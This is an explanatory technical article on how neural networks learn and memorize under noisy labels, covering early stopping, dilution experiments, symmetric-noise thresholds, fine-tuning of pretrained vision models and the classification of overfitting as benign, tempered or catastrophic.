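With ten classes and p = 50%, a rise in true accuracy from 70% to 90% appears as a rise from 40% to 50% in accuracy measured on the noisy labels. Measured accuracy is lower but peaks at the same time, because the redrawn labels are unrelated to the inputs and the network's predictions match them one time in C, however good the network is.

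### Dropout and random-label prediction heads

Regularization can also limit memorization. Arpit and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and separately with random labels, using many strengths of dropout, weight decay and added noise. They looked for methods that lowered training accuracy on random labels without lowering validation accuracy on real ones. Dropout did this best, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds slightly altered images that the network misclassifies. This is consistent with the earlier finding that regularized networks can still fit random labels, because dropout mainly affected how fast they did so.

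Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, directly measured resistance to a wrong label. They trained two networks of the same kind on CIFAR-10, one with correct labels and the other with 50% label noise, then trained each on a single picture of a deer labeled "cat". The network trained on correct labels took 99 steps to memorize the wrong label, while the other took two. From this they developed a measure called susceptibility. At each point in training, they take one step on a small batch with random labels, record how far the loss on the batch falls, and average these drops over time. Across many networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, susceptibility correlated at 0.88 with the share of wrong training labels that a network had fitted.

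*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer way to measure memorization. Each training image gets a second label, chosen at random and then kept fixed. An extra output layer, the random-label prediction head, learns to predict this label from the network's internal features. The network itself trains only on the ordinary classes, so the head can succeed only if those features identify individual images.

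They tested this on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. After the transformer had trained on ImageNet's ordinary labels, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, from 100,000 possibilities. Its accuracy began to rise shortly before training and test accuracy diverged, around epoch 20. As a check, the team froze the network after each epoch and trained a new head from scratch. The new head failed on the untrained network, so the head alone couldn't have done the memorizing. The 70% means that the final features differ enough between images for a single layer to tell many of them apart, not that the network memorized 70% of its class labels.

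Dropout and weight decay lowered the head's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Becker and colleagues then used the head to reduce memorization by penalizing features from which it could predict the random labels. On ImageNet, this lowered training accuracy but raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. The gain disappeared when they reshuffled the random labels every epoch, which suggests that it came from reduced memorization. The penalty also helped substantially when they added wrong labels to the training set.

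On CIFAR-100, however, the penalty lowered test accuracy, and on small subsets of ImageNet it brought no gain. Becker's team suggests that when a dataset has few images of some kind, the details of individual images can help the network recognize new ones. When the team applied the penalty to the last of the transformer's twelve layers, some memorization shifted to earlier layers, where heads attached to layers 2 to 6 became better at predicting the random labels. Penalizing all twelve layers prevented the shift but didn't improve test accuracy.

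### Why shared patterns come first

Li and colleagues attribute the order of learning to what similar examples have in common. Suppose a training set contains 100 almost identical images whose true class is +1, but ten are labeled −1. The network starts with an output of 0 on all of them and trains on the squared difference between output and label. Each image pulls the output toward its label with a force equal to the label minus the output, so the initial pulls are +1 from ninety images and −1 from ten, for a total of +80. Because the images are so similar, a weight change that raises the output on one raises it on all, including the ten labeled −1.

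The output keeps rising until it reaches 0.8, where the ninety pulls of +0.2 cancel the ten pulls of −1.8. Since 0.8 is closer to +1 than to −1, the network now classifies all 100 images correctly. Fitting the ten wrong labels takes much longer because the network has to use the small differences between the images.

The Jacobian makes this precise. It is a matrix J with one row for each training example and one column for each weight, and each entry gives the change in the output on that example per unit change in that weight. For a small step of gradient descent,

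change in outputs ≈ step size × J Jᵀ × (labels − outputs).

Suppose each row of J has length 1 and any two rows have inner product s, which is close to 1 for similar examples. For n examples, J Jᵀ has one large eigenvalue, 1 + (n − 1)s, for the direction in which all the outputs move together. Its eigenvalue is 1 − s for every direction in which they move apart. With n = 100 and s = 0.99, these eigenvalues are 99.01 and 0.01, so gradient descent learns what the labels have in common about 9,900 times as fast as it learns their differences.

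The gap between labels and outputs is the sum of two parts:

labels − outputs = (true labels − outputs) + (labels − true labels).

In clustered data, the true labels lie mostly in the directions the network learns quickly, and the label errors lie mostly in the directions it learns slowly. With ten wrong labels out of 100, nine-tenths of the squared length of the error vector lies in the slow directions. The remaining tenth lies in the fast directions and keeps the output at 0.8 instead of 1.

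Real images seem to have this structure too. Li and colleagues computed the Jacobian's singular values, which measure the strength of each direction, for a network with about 270,000 weights and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and cars. Only 10 to 20 singular values were larger than a tenth of the largest. The distribution looked similar before training, when the weights were random, and after it.

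Memorization also moves the weights further from their starting values. To fit two inputs that lie within a distance ε₀ of each other but have labels at least δ apart, a network must turn a small difference in input into a large difference in output. Li and colleagues proved that, for a randomly initialized network with one hidden layer, this requires moving the weights by at least a constant times δ/ε₀. In their experiment on 3,000 MNIST images, a network's weights moved further when more labels were corrupted.

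### The guarantee for clustered data

Their main theorem applies to a dataset of K clusters of roughly equal size. All inputs have length 1, and each lies within ε₀ of its cluster's center. Every cluster belongs to a single class, though a class may have several clusters. Each class has a value between −1 and 1, and δ is the smallest distance between the values of any two classes. At most a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster may be wrong.

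The network has one hidden layer of k units with a smooth activation function. Gradient descent changes only the hidden layer's weights, starting from random normal values, and uses the squared loss with a suitable fixed step size. Apart from logarithmic factors, the theorem requires

- k ≥ c₁K²‖C‖⁴/λ⁴,
- ε₀ ≤ c₂δλ²/K², and
- ρ ≤ δ/8.

Here C is the matrix of cluster centers and ‖C‖ is its largest singular value. λ must be positive, and it is larger when the centers are easier for the network to distinguish. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend only on the activation function. If the conditions hold, after a number of steps proportional to ‖C‖²/λ, the network's output is closest to the true class value for every input within ε₀ of a cluster center, including every training example with a wrong label. This happens with probability at least 1 − 3/K¹⁰⁰ − Ke^(−100d), where d is the number of values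 in an input.

With two classes at −1 and +1, δ is 2, so up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. A limit of this kind is needed because changing a share ρ of the labels can move a cluster's average label, by at most 2ρ. The average stays closest to the true value as long as this shift is less than δ/2, so ρ must be less than δ/4. The theorem allows half of that, which leaves room for the network's output to differ from the average. For two classes, the average itself picks the wrong class only when more than half the labels in the cluster are wrong.

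The guarantee weakens as the number of classes grows. Ten evenly spaced values between −1 and 1 are 2/9 apart, so ρ can be at most 1/36, or 2.8%. In the MNIST experiment, about 45% of the labels were wrong. The theorem therefore supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't explain how the network tolerated so much noise. Part of the difference arises because the theorem represents all the classes as values of a single output, whereas practical classifiers have a separate output for each class.

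The wrong labels in the theorem don't have to be random. Within the limit, an adversary could choose which examples to mislabel and which wrong class to give them. The limit applies to each cluster separately. Suppose 50,000 examples from two classes form 100 clusters of 500. The guarantee can hold with 12,500 wrong labels if each cluster has 125, but it no longer applies if a single cluster has 126, even if those are the only wrong labels in the dataset (about 0.25% of it). The network may still learn the correct classes without the guarantee. But if 251 labels in one cluster are wrong, most of its examples have the wrong class, and early stopping can't help because the network learns that class first.

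### Errors from the web and from people

Random errors rarely form a pattern, but errors in collected data may. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) gathered images through Google image search and paid workers to judge whether each image matched its label. They then used the mislabeled images to replace up to 80% of the images in two datasets: Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class version of ImageNet, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models. For comparison, they made versions with random wrong labels at the same rates.

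With random errors, accuracy peaked and then dropped, and the drop was larger with more noise. The drop was much smaller with web errors, and close to zero on Stanford Cars. Jiang and colleagues concluded that on web errors, networks "may not learn patterns first" and early stopping may be less useful.

The advice on early stopping follows from the result, but the conclusion about the order of learning is less certain. The drop from peak to final accuracy measures how much harm late training does, but it doesn't show when the network fits the wrong labels. Web errors also did less harm overall. On Stanford Cars, networks trained from scratch reached an average peak accuracy of 77.7% with web errors and 53.8% with random ones. Many of the wrong web images belonged to none of the dataset's classes, so a network could memorize them without learning to confuse one car with another. It might have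 memorized them late in training with little effect on test accuracy.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabeled. The labelers' mistakes depended on the input, as in Clothing1M, and were harder to handle than artificial label errors.

### Does the order hold for pretrained networks?

Many current systems are built by fine-tuning, which means taking a network already trained on a large dataset and training it further on a smaller one. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned two such pretrained networks on data with human, web and random label errors. The table shows the results for one of them, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the share of training images on which the network's prediction differed from the label.

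| Labels | Actually wrong | Differed after 2 epochs | Differed after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Human, fewest errors | 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| Human, one worker per image | 16.5% | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| Random errors, lower rate | 20.3% | 22.0% | 0.2% |
| Human, most errors | 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| Random errors, higher rate | 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.9% |

After two epochs, the network's predictions differed from the given labels about as often as those labels were wrong. After 40 epochs, it had fitted nearly all the labels. This held for human labeling errors as well as random ones.

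The network separated right labels from wrong ones less cleanly on CIFAR-100. After two epochs, it disagreed with 42.0% of the human labels, close to the 41.3% that were wrong. But it also disagreed with 8.8% of the labels in the original dataset, so it probably hadn't yet learned some of the right labels and had already fitted some of the wrong ones. About a third of the wrong human labels named a class closely related to the true one.

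In *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, the same team (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that early updates use structure shared by many examples, while later ones rely more on narrow structure that helps less on new data. They measured how widely the gradients of individual examples differed in 90 fine-tuning runs on language tasks and 20 on images. In every language run, the gradients differed more as the gap between training and validation accuracy grew, and the image runs showed the same association. This fits the proposed explanation, but an association doesn't establish the cause.

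Some developers freeze a pretrained network and train only a small classifier on its features. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, did this with skin images and found that the losses of right and wrong labels overlapped by 53% to 61%. They concluded that low loss is an unreliable sign of a correct label. In their results, however, low loss still helped identify correct labels, though less so when the wrong labels were plausible. With 40% random noise, 95.2% of the labels were right among the 38.9% of examples with the lowest loss. When the wrong labels were similar-looking diagnoses instead, 82.2% were right in a selection of about the same size.

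Networks also learn the true pattern before the wrong labels outside image classification. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), earlier work on the language model BERT found a fitting phase, then a settling phase, and finally a memorization phase. *Differential-informed Sample Selection Accelerates Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that networks trained to match images with captions learn clean patterns first, but that a simple loss threshold can't precisely separate right pairs from wrong ones.

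### When the rule is harder to find than the labels

Two experiments with addition show that the order depends on the task. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (*Reason to Rote*, 2025) trained a small language model from scratch to add four-digit numbers, with 5% of the training answers wrong. By step 4,000, the model predicted the correct first digit for nearly all the problems with wrong training answers, even though it had never seen the right answers to them. It began to memorize the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

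Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a different order in modular addition, where sums wrap around to 0 at 113, like hours on a clock. Their networks fitted the wrong labels slightly before the right ones, and both long before they could solve new problems. This delayed success on new examples is called grokking, and Du and colleagues also mention it as an exception to the usual order.

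The difference probably depends on whether similar examples have similar answers. In ordinary addition, problems with the same leading digits usually have sums that begin with the same digit or the next one. In Liu and Lu's task, each number is a separate symbol, so the input doesn't show that 17 is close to 18. Two problems that share one number but differ in the other always have different answers. Until the network finds the arithmetic rule, similar examples therefore support the right labels no more than the wrong ones.

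That explains why the right labels have no head start, but not why the wrong ones were slightly ahead. Liu and Lu attribute this to full-batch training, in which every update uses the entire training set. The right and wrong labels pulled the weights in partly conflicting directions, and the updates had a larger effect per example on the wrong labels, which were fewer. They expect the effect to weaken or disappear with the small batches that are normally used.

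They report the same order on MNIST, but the evidence there is weak. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the right ones after one update, and 6.47% and 46.29% after the second. A network that ignored the wrong labels would match about as many of them by chance. If it predicts the true class 2.86% of the time and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes, it will match 97.14/9, or 10.8%, of them. The same calculation gives 6.0% for the second update.

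Networks trained on modular addition eventually learned the rule, even when memorized labels obscured it. Liu and Lu trained networks with 80% of the labels wrong, then kept only the strongest repeating wave pattern in each hidden unit's weights. The altered networks solved nearly all new problems correctly.

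## How can a network learn when wrong labels outnumber right ones?

A network can learn from mostly wrong labels if the right label is still the most common for each kind of input and there are enough examples to distinguish that lead from chance. Rolnick and colleagues showed this by raising the dilution ratio α, which lowers the share of correct labels but not their number.

### The dilution experiments

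The table gives the best result at the highest dilution ratio on each dataset. A residual network (ResNet) is a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. For ImageNet, the table reports top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the five classes the network scores highest.

| Dataset | α | Right labels | Each wrong class | Network | Test accuracy |
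|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | Convolutional, 4 layers | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | ResNet, 101 layers | Over 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | ResNet, 18 layers | Over 70% (top-5) |

With K classes and α random labels for every correct one, the right class is 1 + K/α times as common as each wrong class. It was 1.1 times as common on MNIST at α = 100, twice as common on CIFAR-10 at α = 10, and 201 times as common on ImageNet at α = 5. The MNIST labels therefore carried by far the weakest signal, though MNIST's images are also the easiest to classify. The ImageNet result is less extreme than it sounds, because the random labels were spread over 1,000 classes.

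Larger networks generally tolerated label noise better. On MNIST at α = 100, a perceptron classified about 40% of test images correctly, compared with 91% for the convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, the 101-layer ResNet lost accuracy more slowly than convolutional networks with four or six layers as label noise increased.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also mattered. For every noise level, the team trained separate networks at rates of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 and kept the best one, so the results are for networks trained at a well-chosen rate.

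Choosing the rate would be harder for a developer who has only noisy labels. At α = 100, a rise in true accuracy from 70% to 90% raises accuracy on equally noisy held-out labels only from 10.6% to 10.8%. Even with 60,000 held-out labels, that figure varies by about 0.1 percentage points by chance. Rolnick and colleagues measured accuracy on clean test labels, and they note that people working with noisy data still need a test set that experts have checked.

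### Where the extra examples came from

Most of the added examples were copies of images already in the dataset. At α = 100, each MNIST image appeared once with its correct label and about 100 times with random labels. Because the copies had conflicting labels, these networks couldn't fit every training label.

The copies of a single image usually didn't identify its correct label either. An image had its correct label about 11 times and each wrong one about 10 times, but these counts typically vary by about 3, so the correct label was the most common one for only about one image in six. The network had to combine evidence from different images. MNIST has about 6,000 images of each digit, which together received about 66,000 correct labels and 60,000 of each wrong one. Chance changes these totals by only a few hundred.

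To check whether the copies mattered, the team took 2,500 correctly labeled MNIST images and drew the randomly labeled examples either from the same 2,500 or from the rest of the dataset. The results were essentially identical. A network could have memorized the wrong labels when the images were distinct, so the similar results suggest that memorization did little damage in that test. But MNIST has only enough images to run this comparison up to a dilution ratio of 23, far below 100.

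In another test, the team diluted CIFAR-10 with other kinds of images. Randomly labeled images from CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy only about half as much as randomly labeled CIFAR-10 images, and randomly labeled images of pure noise didn't lower it. A wrong label on an unrelated picture has little bearing on how to classify an airplane or a cat. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that mislabeled images from the web did less harm than random errors.

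### Why the true class still gives the lowest loss

Take an input whose true class is t, and let q₁ to q_K be the probabilities that the network gives to the K classes. For each correct label there are α random ones, and on average α/K of them name any given class. The average cross-entropy loss over all these labels is

average loss = −[log q_t + (α/K)(log q₁ + … + log q_K)] / (1 + α).

The first term comes from the correct label and falls as the network becomes more confident in t. The rest comes from the random labels and is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. A larger α gives the random labels more weight.

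To find the best compromise, let w_k be the share of labels that name class k. The average loss is then −(w₁ log q₁ + … + w_K log q_K), which is lowest when q_k = w_k for every class. Any other probabilities raise the loss by the sum of −w_k log(q_k/w_k) over all classes. Because log x is never larger than x − 1, this sum is at least the sum of w_k − q_k, which is zero because the w_k and the q_k each add up to 1.

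With ten classes and α = 20, there are 20 random labels for each correct one, or two per class on average. The true class therefore gets 3 of every 21 labels and each other class gets 2. The best prediction matches these proportions, giving the true class a probability of 14.3% and each other class 9.5%. Its confidence is very low, but its top choice is right, and accuracy depends only on the top choice.

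Learning this lowers the average loss only slightly, from 2.303 for a network that gives every class 10% to 2.293 for the best prediction. Being confident raises the loss by much more. A network that gives the true class 91% and each other class 1% has an average loss of 3.96, even though its answer is correct.

This calculation assumes that the network gives similar answers to similar inputs. If each image has only one label, a network that memorizes every label can push its training loss far below 2.293, toward zero. The calculation therefore explains why training favors the true class over any other answer shared by similar images, but not why the network wouldn't go on to memorize the labels.

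### How errors cancel within a batch

On average, a diluted dataset pushes the score of class k up by w_k − q_k. At the start of training, when the network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 10%, the push on the true class at α = 20 is 3/21 − 1/10, or 0.043. With only correct labels it would be 0.9, 21 times as large. The downward pushes on the other classes shrink by the same factor, so the random labels weaken the average update without changing its direction.

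Rolnick and colleagues describe the effect of noise on large batches this way, but the description is exact only while the probabilities are equal. Once the network favors a class, the random labels also pull it back toward equal probabilities. This limits its confidence without changing which class it gives the highest probability.

A real batch contains only a sample of the labels, so the errors cancel imperfectly. In a batch of 128 digits at α = 20, about six images have their true labels and 122 have random labels, which are correct by chance one time in ten. Of the roughly 13 images of a 7, an average of 1.8 have the label "7" and 1.2 have any particular wrong label. Chance typically changes this difference by 1.7, about three times the average lead of 0.6, so a wrong label often outnumbers "7" in a single batch. Over 100 batches, the lead grows a hundredfold, to about 61, but the chance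 variation grows only tenfold, to about 17.

Rolnick and colleagues say that noise reduces the effective batch size, because most labels roughly cancel out and only a small signal remains. When they trained a two-layer convolutional network on MNIST with batch sizes from 32 to 256, larger batches made the network more tolerant of noise.

They also simulated an infinitely large batch by training on correctly labeled images with the average-loss formula above. Accuracy then didn't fall as α increased. This supports their explanation that chance variation lowers accuracy, but the formula removes both the variation between batches and the variation that comes from having a limited number of labels. A larger batch reduces only the first.

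A lower learning rate helps for a similar reason, since shorter steps let the network average its updates over more batches. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate for a four-layer convolutional network fell as noise increased. A rate of 1 was best with clean labels but made training unstable with noisy ones.

### How many correct labels are enough?

Accuracy also depends on the number of correct labels. On MNIST, the convolutional network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy at α = 10, and about 10,000 at α = 50. Accuracy was much lower with fewer correct labels and soon leveled off with more. Given enough data, the networks reached similar results at different noise levels. An 18-layer ResNet showed a similar pattern on ImageNet.

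A simple calculation gives nearly the same growth. Among N labels for similar inputs, the right class leads each wrong one by N/(1 + α) on average, while chance variation in that lead grows with √N. To keep the lead equally clear as noise rises, N must grow in proportion to (1 + α)². Only one in every 1 + α labels comes from the correctly labeled set, so that set must grow in proportion to 1 + α. Going from α = 10 to α = 50 would increase it from 2,000 labels to about 9,300, slightly below the 10,000 that the experiment required. The total number of labels in the experiment rose much faster, from 22,000 to 510,000.

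Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, derive the same growth from a general theory. Their measure, relative signal strength, compares how far the most likely class leads under the noisy labels with how far it leads under the true ones. At a given input,

relative signal strength = the smallest value, over all classes j, of (highest noisy probability − noisy probability of j) / (highest true probability − true probability of j).

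Suppose the true class is certain, and 60% of the noisy labels are correct, while 30% and 10% fall on two other classes. The ratios are (0.6 − 0.3)/1 and (0.6 − 0.1)/1, and the signal strength is the smaller of these, 0.3. If a wrong class is the most common label, the strength is 0. Dilution shrinks every lead by the same factor, 1/(1 + α), so the strength equals that factor at every input.

The theory bounds the excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best possible classifier. Let κ be a chosen signal strength and ε the share of inputs whose strength is no higher than κ. For a method that picks the classifier with the fewest errors on N noisy training labels, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

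average excess error ≤ ε + (1/κ)√(V/N).

Here V measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, much as the VC dimension does for two classes. Under dilution, one can choose κ just below 1/(1 + α), which makes ε zero. The bound then stays constant if N grows as (1 + α)², as in the simple count. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the factor 1/κ for every problem of this kind.

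Like the classical bounds, this one guarantees nothing for a network that can fit any labels, because V is then at least N. For such networks, the support for the scaling rule comes from the simple count and the experiments.

The need for correct labels also explains why dilution does less harm than replacement. Replacing 98% of the labels gives the same mix of labels as diluting at α = 50. But dilution keeps all 60,000 of MNIST's correct labels, six times the required number, while replacement leaves only about 1,200 untouched, roughly an eighth of the required number. Rolnick and colleagues conclude that losing correct examples is more destructive than adding noisy ones. They also found that for a given number of training examples, clean labels always worked better than noisy ones.

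### When the errors favor one class

Real labeling errors tend to favor particular classes, so Rolnick and colleagues also tested structured noise on MNIST at α = 20. They varied how common the most frequent wrong class was with a parameter δ, from δ = 0, where all wrong classes were equally common, to δ = 1, where the most frequent wrong class was as common as the true one. The other wrong classes fell in between on a sliding scale.

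They ordered the wrong classes in three ways: the most easily confused digits first, the least easily confused first, and at random. They found which digits a network confuses by training it repeatedly on a small part of MNIST and recording its mistakes.

With all three orders, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until δ approached 1, where it collapsed. The random order did slightly more harm than the order that favored easily confused digits. The loss calculation predicts the collapse. Loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the shares of the labels, so when a wrong class is as common as the true one, the network learns to give both the same probability. If the wrong class became more common, the network would learn to predict it instead.

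At α = 20, changing a small share of the labels can produce this tie. Suppose images of a 7 have 21,000 labels under uniform noise, of which about 3,000 are "7" and about 2,000 are each other digit. Changing 500 labels from "7" to "1", or 2.4% of the total, leaves both digits with about 2,500. The network tolerates the 18,000 wrong labels only because they are spread over nine classes.

In these tests, the wrong label could depend on an image's true class but not on anything else about the image. Rolnick and colleagues repeat in their conclusion that their studies "focus on non-adversarial noise".

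### The threshold for evenly spread errors

When errors are spread evenly across K classes, the labels stop identifying the true class once the flipped fraction reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for 1,000. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), Priebe, Huang and colleagues proved that below this threshold, certain networks approach the accuracy of the best possible classifier as the number of training examples grows without limit.

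In symmetric noise, each label is wrong with probability a, and a wrong label is equally likely to name any of the other K − 1 classes. If an input belongs to class k with probability p_k, its noisy label names class k with probability

r_k = (1 − a)p_k + (1 − p_k)a/(K − 1) = a/(K − 1) + (1 − aK/(K − 1))p_k.

As long as a is below (K − 1)/K, the factor in front of p_k is positive, so classes with a higher true probability also have a higher noisy one. With ten classes and 80% of the labels wrong, an ambiguous picture that is a cat with probability 60% and a dog with probability 40% gets the label "cat" 15.6% of the time and "dog" 13.3%. When 90% of the labels are wrong, the picture gets each label 10% of the time. Beyond that, the order reverses and the most probable class becomes the least common label.

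The rest of the proof requires the network to be consistent. This means that its estimates of the noisy probabilities r_k become correct in the limit. In symbols, the average over inputs of

|estimate of r₁ − r₁| + … + |estimate of r_K − r_K|

must approach zero as the number of training examples goes to infinity. The classifier then picks the class with the highest estimate, which is also the class with the highest true probability. It doesn't need to know the noise rate.

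Consistency is a strong requirement that large networks don't automatically meet. Priebe and colleagues rely on earlier proofs for fully connected and convolutional networks that have fewer weights than training examples in the limit. For networks with more weights than examples, they cite a proof that requires a suitable starting point, step size and number of training steps. The theorem also assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the same source as future inputs. It doesn't give a number of examples that is enough to reach a particular accuracy.

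In the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks lost accuracy slowly until nearly 90% of the labels were flipped. The researchers didn't make sure that the networks fit every training label, and trained them for only three epochs on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10. Such short training works much like early stopping, so the experiments don't show that a network would still do well after fitting all its wrong labels.

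The 90% threshold is far above the 2.8% that the early-stopping theorem for clustered data allows with ten classes. But it applies only when the errors are random and spread evenly across the wrong classes, while the theorem holds even if an adversary chooses the errors within each cluster. When Priebe and colleagues instead changed all of a class's wrong labels to the next class in the list, the threshold fell to 50%, because the correct label then had to outnumber only one wrong label.

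With two classes, the error rates also have to be equal. Suppose 40% of negative examples get a positive label and 10% of positive examples get a negative one. An input that is truly positive 20% of the time then gets a positive label 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50% of the time. A classifier that learns the noisy labels perfectly will therefore classify any input that is truly positive more than 20% of the time as positive. Just above that threshold, it is wrong nearly 80% of the time, while answering "negative" would be wrong only about 20% of the time. Priebe and colleagues cite a formula by Gábor Lugosi that gives the same fourfold increase in error for these rates. That increase is the worst case, since inputs whose class is certain still get the right answer.

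Zhu and colleagues worked out exactly which kinds of noise leave the best answer unchanged. If every input certainly belongs to one class, the right label only has to be the most common label for that input. This explains why the structured noise did so little harm on MNIST, where few digits are ambiguous. If classes may overlap in any way, the errors must be spread evenly over the wrong classes for each input, although the error rate may differ between inputs. Otherwise, the errors always favor a wrong class for some ambiguous inputs.

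Real labeling errors don't always meet even the weaker condition. In *LiLAW*, Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) note that the clothing collection Clothing1M fails a slightly stricter version of it in at least two or three classes. Human labels for CIFAR-10 come closer. In the noisiest set, 40.2% of labels are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most likely label is wrong for at most about 4% of inputs.

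### Current vision models under heavy noise

With heavy label noise, the accuracy of a current pretrained vision model depends largely on how much of the model the developer retrains. In their fine-tuning experiments, Li and colleagues retrained all the weights. With about 60% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong at random, test accuracy after 40 epochs fell from 98.4% to 48.1% for a small vision transformer, and from 98.6% to 52.4% for ConvNeXt-T, a recent convolutional network.

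The labels were still informative, because the right class had about 40% of them and each wrong class had less than 7%. When the team removed the examples its audit flagged as mislabeled and retrained, accuracy rose to 94.7% and 91.0%. Removing the same number of random examples raised it by less than two points, so the gain came from the choice of which examples to remove.

Zhu and colleagues suggest leaving a pretrained network unchanged and training only a linear classifier on its features. They used DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. As the share of random label errors in CIFAR-10 increased, the linear classifier's accuracy stayed nearly flat, while a ResNet-50 trained in full got steadily worse.

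In *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2024) also trained a linear layer on DINOv2 features. The table compares their results with those for the fully fine-tuned vision transformer on the same human labels, about 40% of which are wrong.

| Dataset | What the team trained | Clean labels | Human labels, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All weights of a small vision transformer | 98.4% | 72.1% |
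| CIFAR-10 | Linear layer on DINOv2 features | 99.4% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | All weights of a small vision transformer | 90.8% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear layer on DINOv2 features | 93.4% | 83.1% |

The difference between the pretrained networks explains little of the gap with noisy labels, because their accuracies with clean labels are less than three points apart. Early stopping doesn't explain the gap either. Di Salvo's team used it, but Zhu's team fitted its linear classifier without it and got 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and 83.2% on CIFAR-100. A linear layer has too few adjustable weights to memorize 50,000 unrelated labels.

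Training only part of a network can help in the same way. Moturu and colleagues trained the last two layers of a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 80.9% with clean labels and 75.2% with 50% random noise. When they fine-tuned all of a smaller network on medical images, 50% noise reduced accuracy from 95.5% to 92.9% on the PathMNIST dataset, but from 68.7% to 31.8% on TissueMNIST.

Even with good features, a network needs enough correct labels. Di Salvo and colleagues repeated their test with only 50 or 100 CIFAR-10 images per class and 60% of the labels wrong. The linear layer's accuracy was 68.4% with 50 images per class and 81.2% with 100, compared with 95.1% and 97.0% when the labels were clean. DINOv2 represents each image with 1,024 numbers, so a linear layer can generally fit any labels for only 500 or 1,000 images, including wrong ones.

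Their own method did much better with the same features and labels, reaching 93.1% and 96.8%. It first scores the reliability of each training label by how many of the image's nearest neighbors must be counted before a majority of them agree with that label. It then classifies a new image by a vote among the most similar training images, giving more weight to labels with higher scores. The gap shows that the labels contained enough information for high accuracy and that the linear layer made poor use of it.

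Even this method did poorly with two classes and little data. On BreastMNIST, which has 546 training images, flipping 40% of the labels lowered its accuracy from 75.0% to 65.6%. The linear layer's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 52.2%.

The model that does best on clean labels isn't always the most tolerant of label noise. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares three pretrained models on chest X-rays by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. With clean labels, DINOv3 scored 90.3%, its predecessor DINOv2 scored 89.0%, and an older model pretrained on ImageNet scored 86.4%. With 40% label noise, DINOv3 fell to about 78%, or 86.3% of its clean score, while the ImageNet model scored 80.7%.

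A developer can also avoid noisy labels by using a model that needs no labeled examples for the task. CLIP, which matches images with text, can classify pictures from the class names alone. But *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP was more accurate after noise-resistant tuning on unreliable labels than without any labeled examples.

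## What harm do memorized wrong labels do?

A network that memorizes wrong labels may classify new inputs almost as well as before, somewhat worse, or no better than chance. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) call these outcomes benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting. The term "benign overfitting" was already established, and they introduced "tempered" for the middle case. They define each outcome by the test error that remains as the training set grows without limit while the share of wrong labels stays the same.

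| Outcome | Test error with K classes and unlimited data | Example from curve fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest that any classifier can reach | A smooth curve with a thin spike at each wrong value |
| Tempered | Above the lowest possible, but below chance | Straight lines that join neighboring points |
| Catastrophic | 1 − 1/K, the same as random guessing | A polynomial with as many coefficients as points |

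### How a fitted error can stay small

Suppose 1,000 training inputs are evenly spaced along a line of length 1. They all belong to the same class, but 100, chosen at random, have the wrong label. A classifier that fits these wrong labels misclassifies a short stretch of the line around each one. If each stretch reaches halfway to the next input on both sides, it is 1/1,000 long, so the 100 stretches cover 10% of the line.

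With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 wrong labels, each stretch is a tenth as long but there are ten times as many, so they still cover 10% of the line. This is called tempered overfitting, and it happens with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. Overfitting is benign only if the stretches shrink faster than the gaps between inputs. If they covered only a hundredth of each gap, 0.1% of the line would get the wrong class. Overfitting is catastrophic when a wrong label causes errors far beyond the neighboring inputs, as when a polynomial swings widely to pass through one wrong value.

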